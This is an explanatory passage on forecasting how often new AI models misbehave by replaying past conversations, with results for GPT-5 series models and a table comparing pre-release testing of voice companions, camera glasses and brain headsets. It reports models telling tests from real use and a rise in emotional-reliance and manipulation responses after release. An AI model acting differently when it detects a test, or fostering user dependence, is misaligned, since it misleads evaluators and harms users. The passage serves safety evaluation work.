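A developer can also use ordinary conversations to predict how often a new model will misbehave. OpenAI takes a random sample of past conversations and has the new model rewrite the last response in each, as it did for GPT‑5.5. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues checked the accuracy of such predictions by measuring real conversations in the same way after release (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026).

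The researchers tried this on releases in the GPT‑5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations and covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT‑5.4, they finalised their predictions after its release but before looking at the results.

The method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall for 12 of the 13 kinds of prohibited content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, got 7 of the 13 right. On average, the method's predicted rates were wrong by a factor of about 1.75.

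For GPT‑5.4, though, the predictions were no better overall than simply assuming that it would misbehave as often as GPT‑5.2. They were worse for emotional reliance, a category that includes manipulation in the relationship between user and assistant:

| Emotional reliance | Responses per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| GPT‑5.2 in real use | 12.6 |
| Prediction for GPT‑5.4 | 10.6 |
| GPT‑5.4 in real use | 32.1 |

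The actual rate was three times the prediction and about two and a half times the rate for GPT‑5.2. OpenAI had been testing for emotional reliance for months by then and had also replayed conversations, but it found the rise only by measuring real use.

It is unclear why this prediction failed. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, which the researchers think better engineering could fix. Another possible explanation is that reliance builds up over several responses, whereas the simulation replaces only one. But in preliminary experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

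Replaying conversations helps with models that recognise tests. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT‑5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of runs from ordinary test suites as tests. It labelled only 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and a similar share of replayed ones.

Outsiders can use the method too. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. The average error rose to a factor of 2.44, which is still small enough to tell a common problem from a rare one.

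A new channel has no past conversations to replay, which is a more basic problem for the method. Replaying text chats instead can't show how people will respond to a voice that interrupts them. The researchers warn that their results don't show that the method would cope with "step-changes in model affordances", meaning big changes in what a model can do or access.

Even a second version of a voice product would be difficult to test by replaying saved conversations. GPT‑Live chooses many times a second whether to speak or listen, so the user in a recording would still be reacting to the old model's timing. A developer of camera glasses would need saved video, which privacy rules may require it to delete, but it could use conversations from volunteers who had agreed to let it keep everything.

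### Comparing three products

How much testing a product needs before release depends on how bad the harm could be, whether anyone can undo it, how soon it shows, and whether the provider is allowed to collect the data needed to detect it. The table applies these criteria to three products. The entries for glasses and headsets are largely judgements, because nobody has documented manipulation through either.

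| | Voice companion | Camera glasses | Consumer brain headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Severity** | Potentially very high: text chatbots have already reinforced delusions | Probably moderate: mostly bad purchases and misplaced trust | Probably low now, because headsets read moods poorly; higher with better sensors or stimulation |
| **Reversibility** | Poor: dependence can outlast the product, and losing a companion can hurt | Mixed: a wearer can return a purchase, but a bystander can't undo a leaked recording | Mixed: a wearer can reverse many decisions but can't change a leaked brain recording |
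| **Time until harm shows** | Days for obvious flattery, months for dependence | Days for a purchase, months for a habit | Unknown |
| **May the provider collect the data?** | Usually the words and the assistant's voice; inferring the user's emotions is more restricted | Only partly, because bystanders haven't agreed | Often only with specific consent |
| **Sensible approach** | A trial of several months with volunteers, then a slow release with a holdback group | Tests in staged scenes, then a limited release that switches the camera signal off at random | Sale for simple measurements, but no use of the readings to persuade until volunteers have tested it |

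The voice companion needs the most evidence before release, even though it is the easiest of the three to monitor. Its worst harms are severe and develop slowly, so many users might already depend on it by the time the company detected them through monitoring. A trial of several months would be expensive, and the model might change before the trial ended. But the company could use the results to decide which warning signs to track in later versions.

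Monitoring after release is better suited to smart glasses, at least for shopping. A wearer can often return a bad purchase, and a company can find out within weeks whether people buy more when the assistant can see what they are looking at. The case for monitoring is weaker when the assistant gives advice about health or relationships, because mistakes there are harder to undo.

The headset is the hardest to monitor because the signals that might reveal manipulation are the ones that the law protects most and that many wearers most want to protect. For now, the headset reads moods poorly, which limits the danger. A company that improved the sensors or added stimulation would need to assess the product again, even if the headset looked the same and had been on sale for years.
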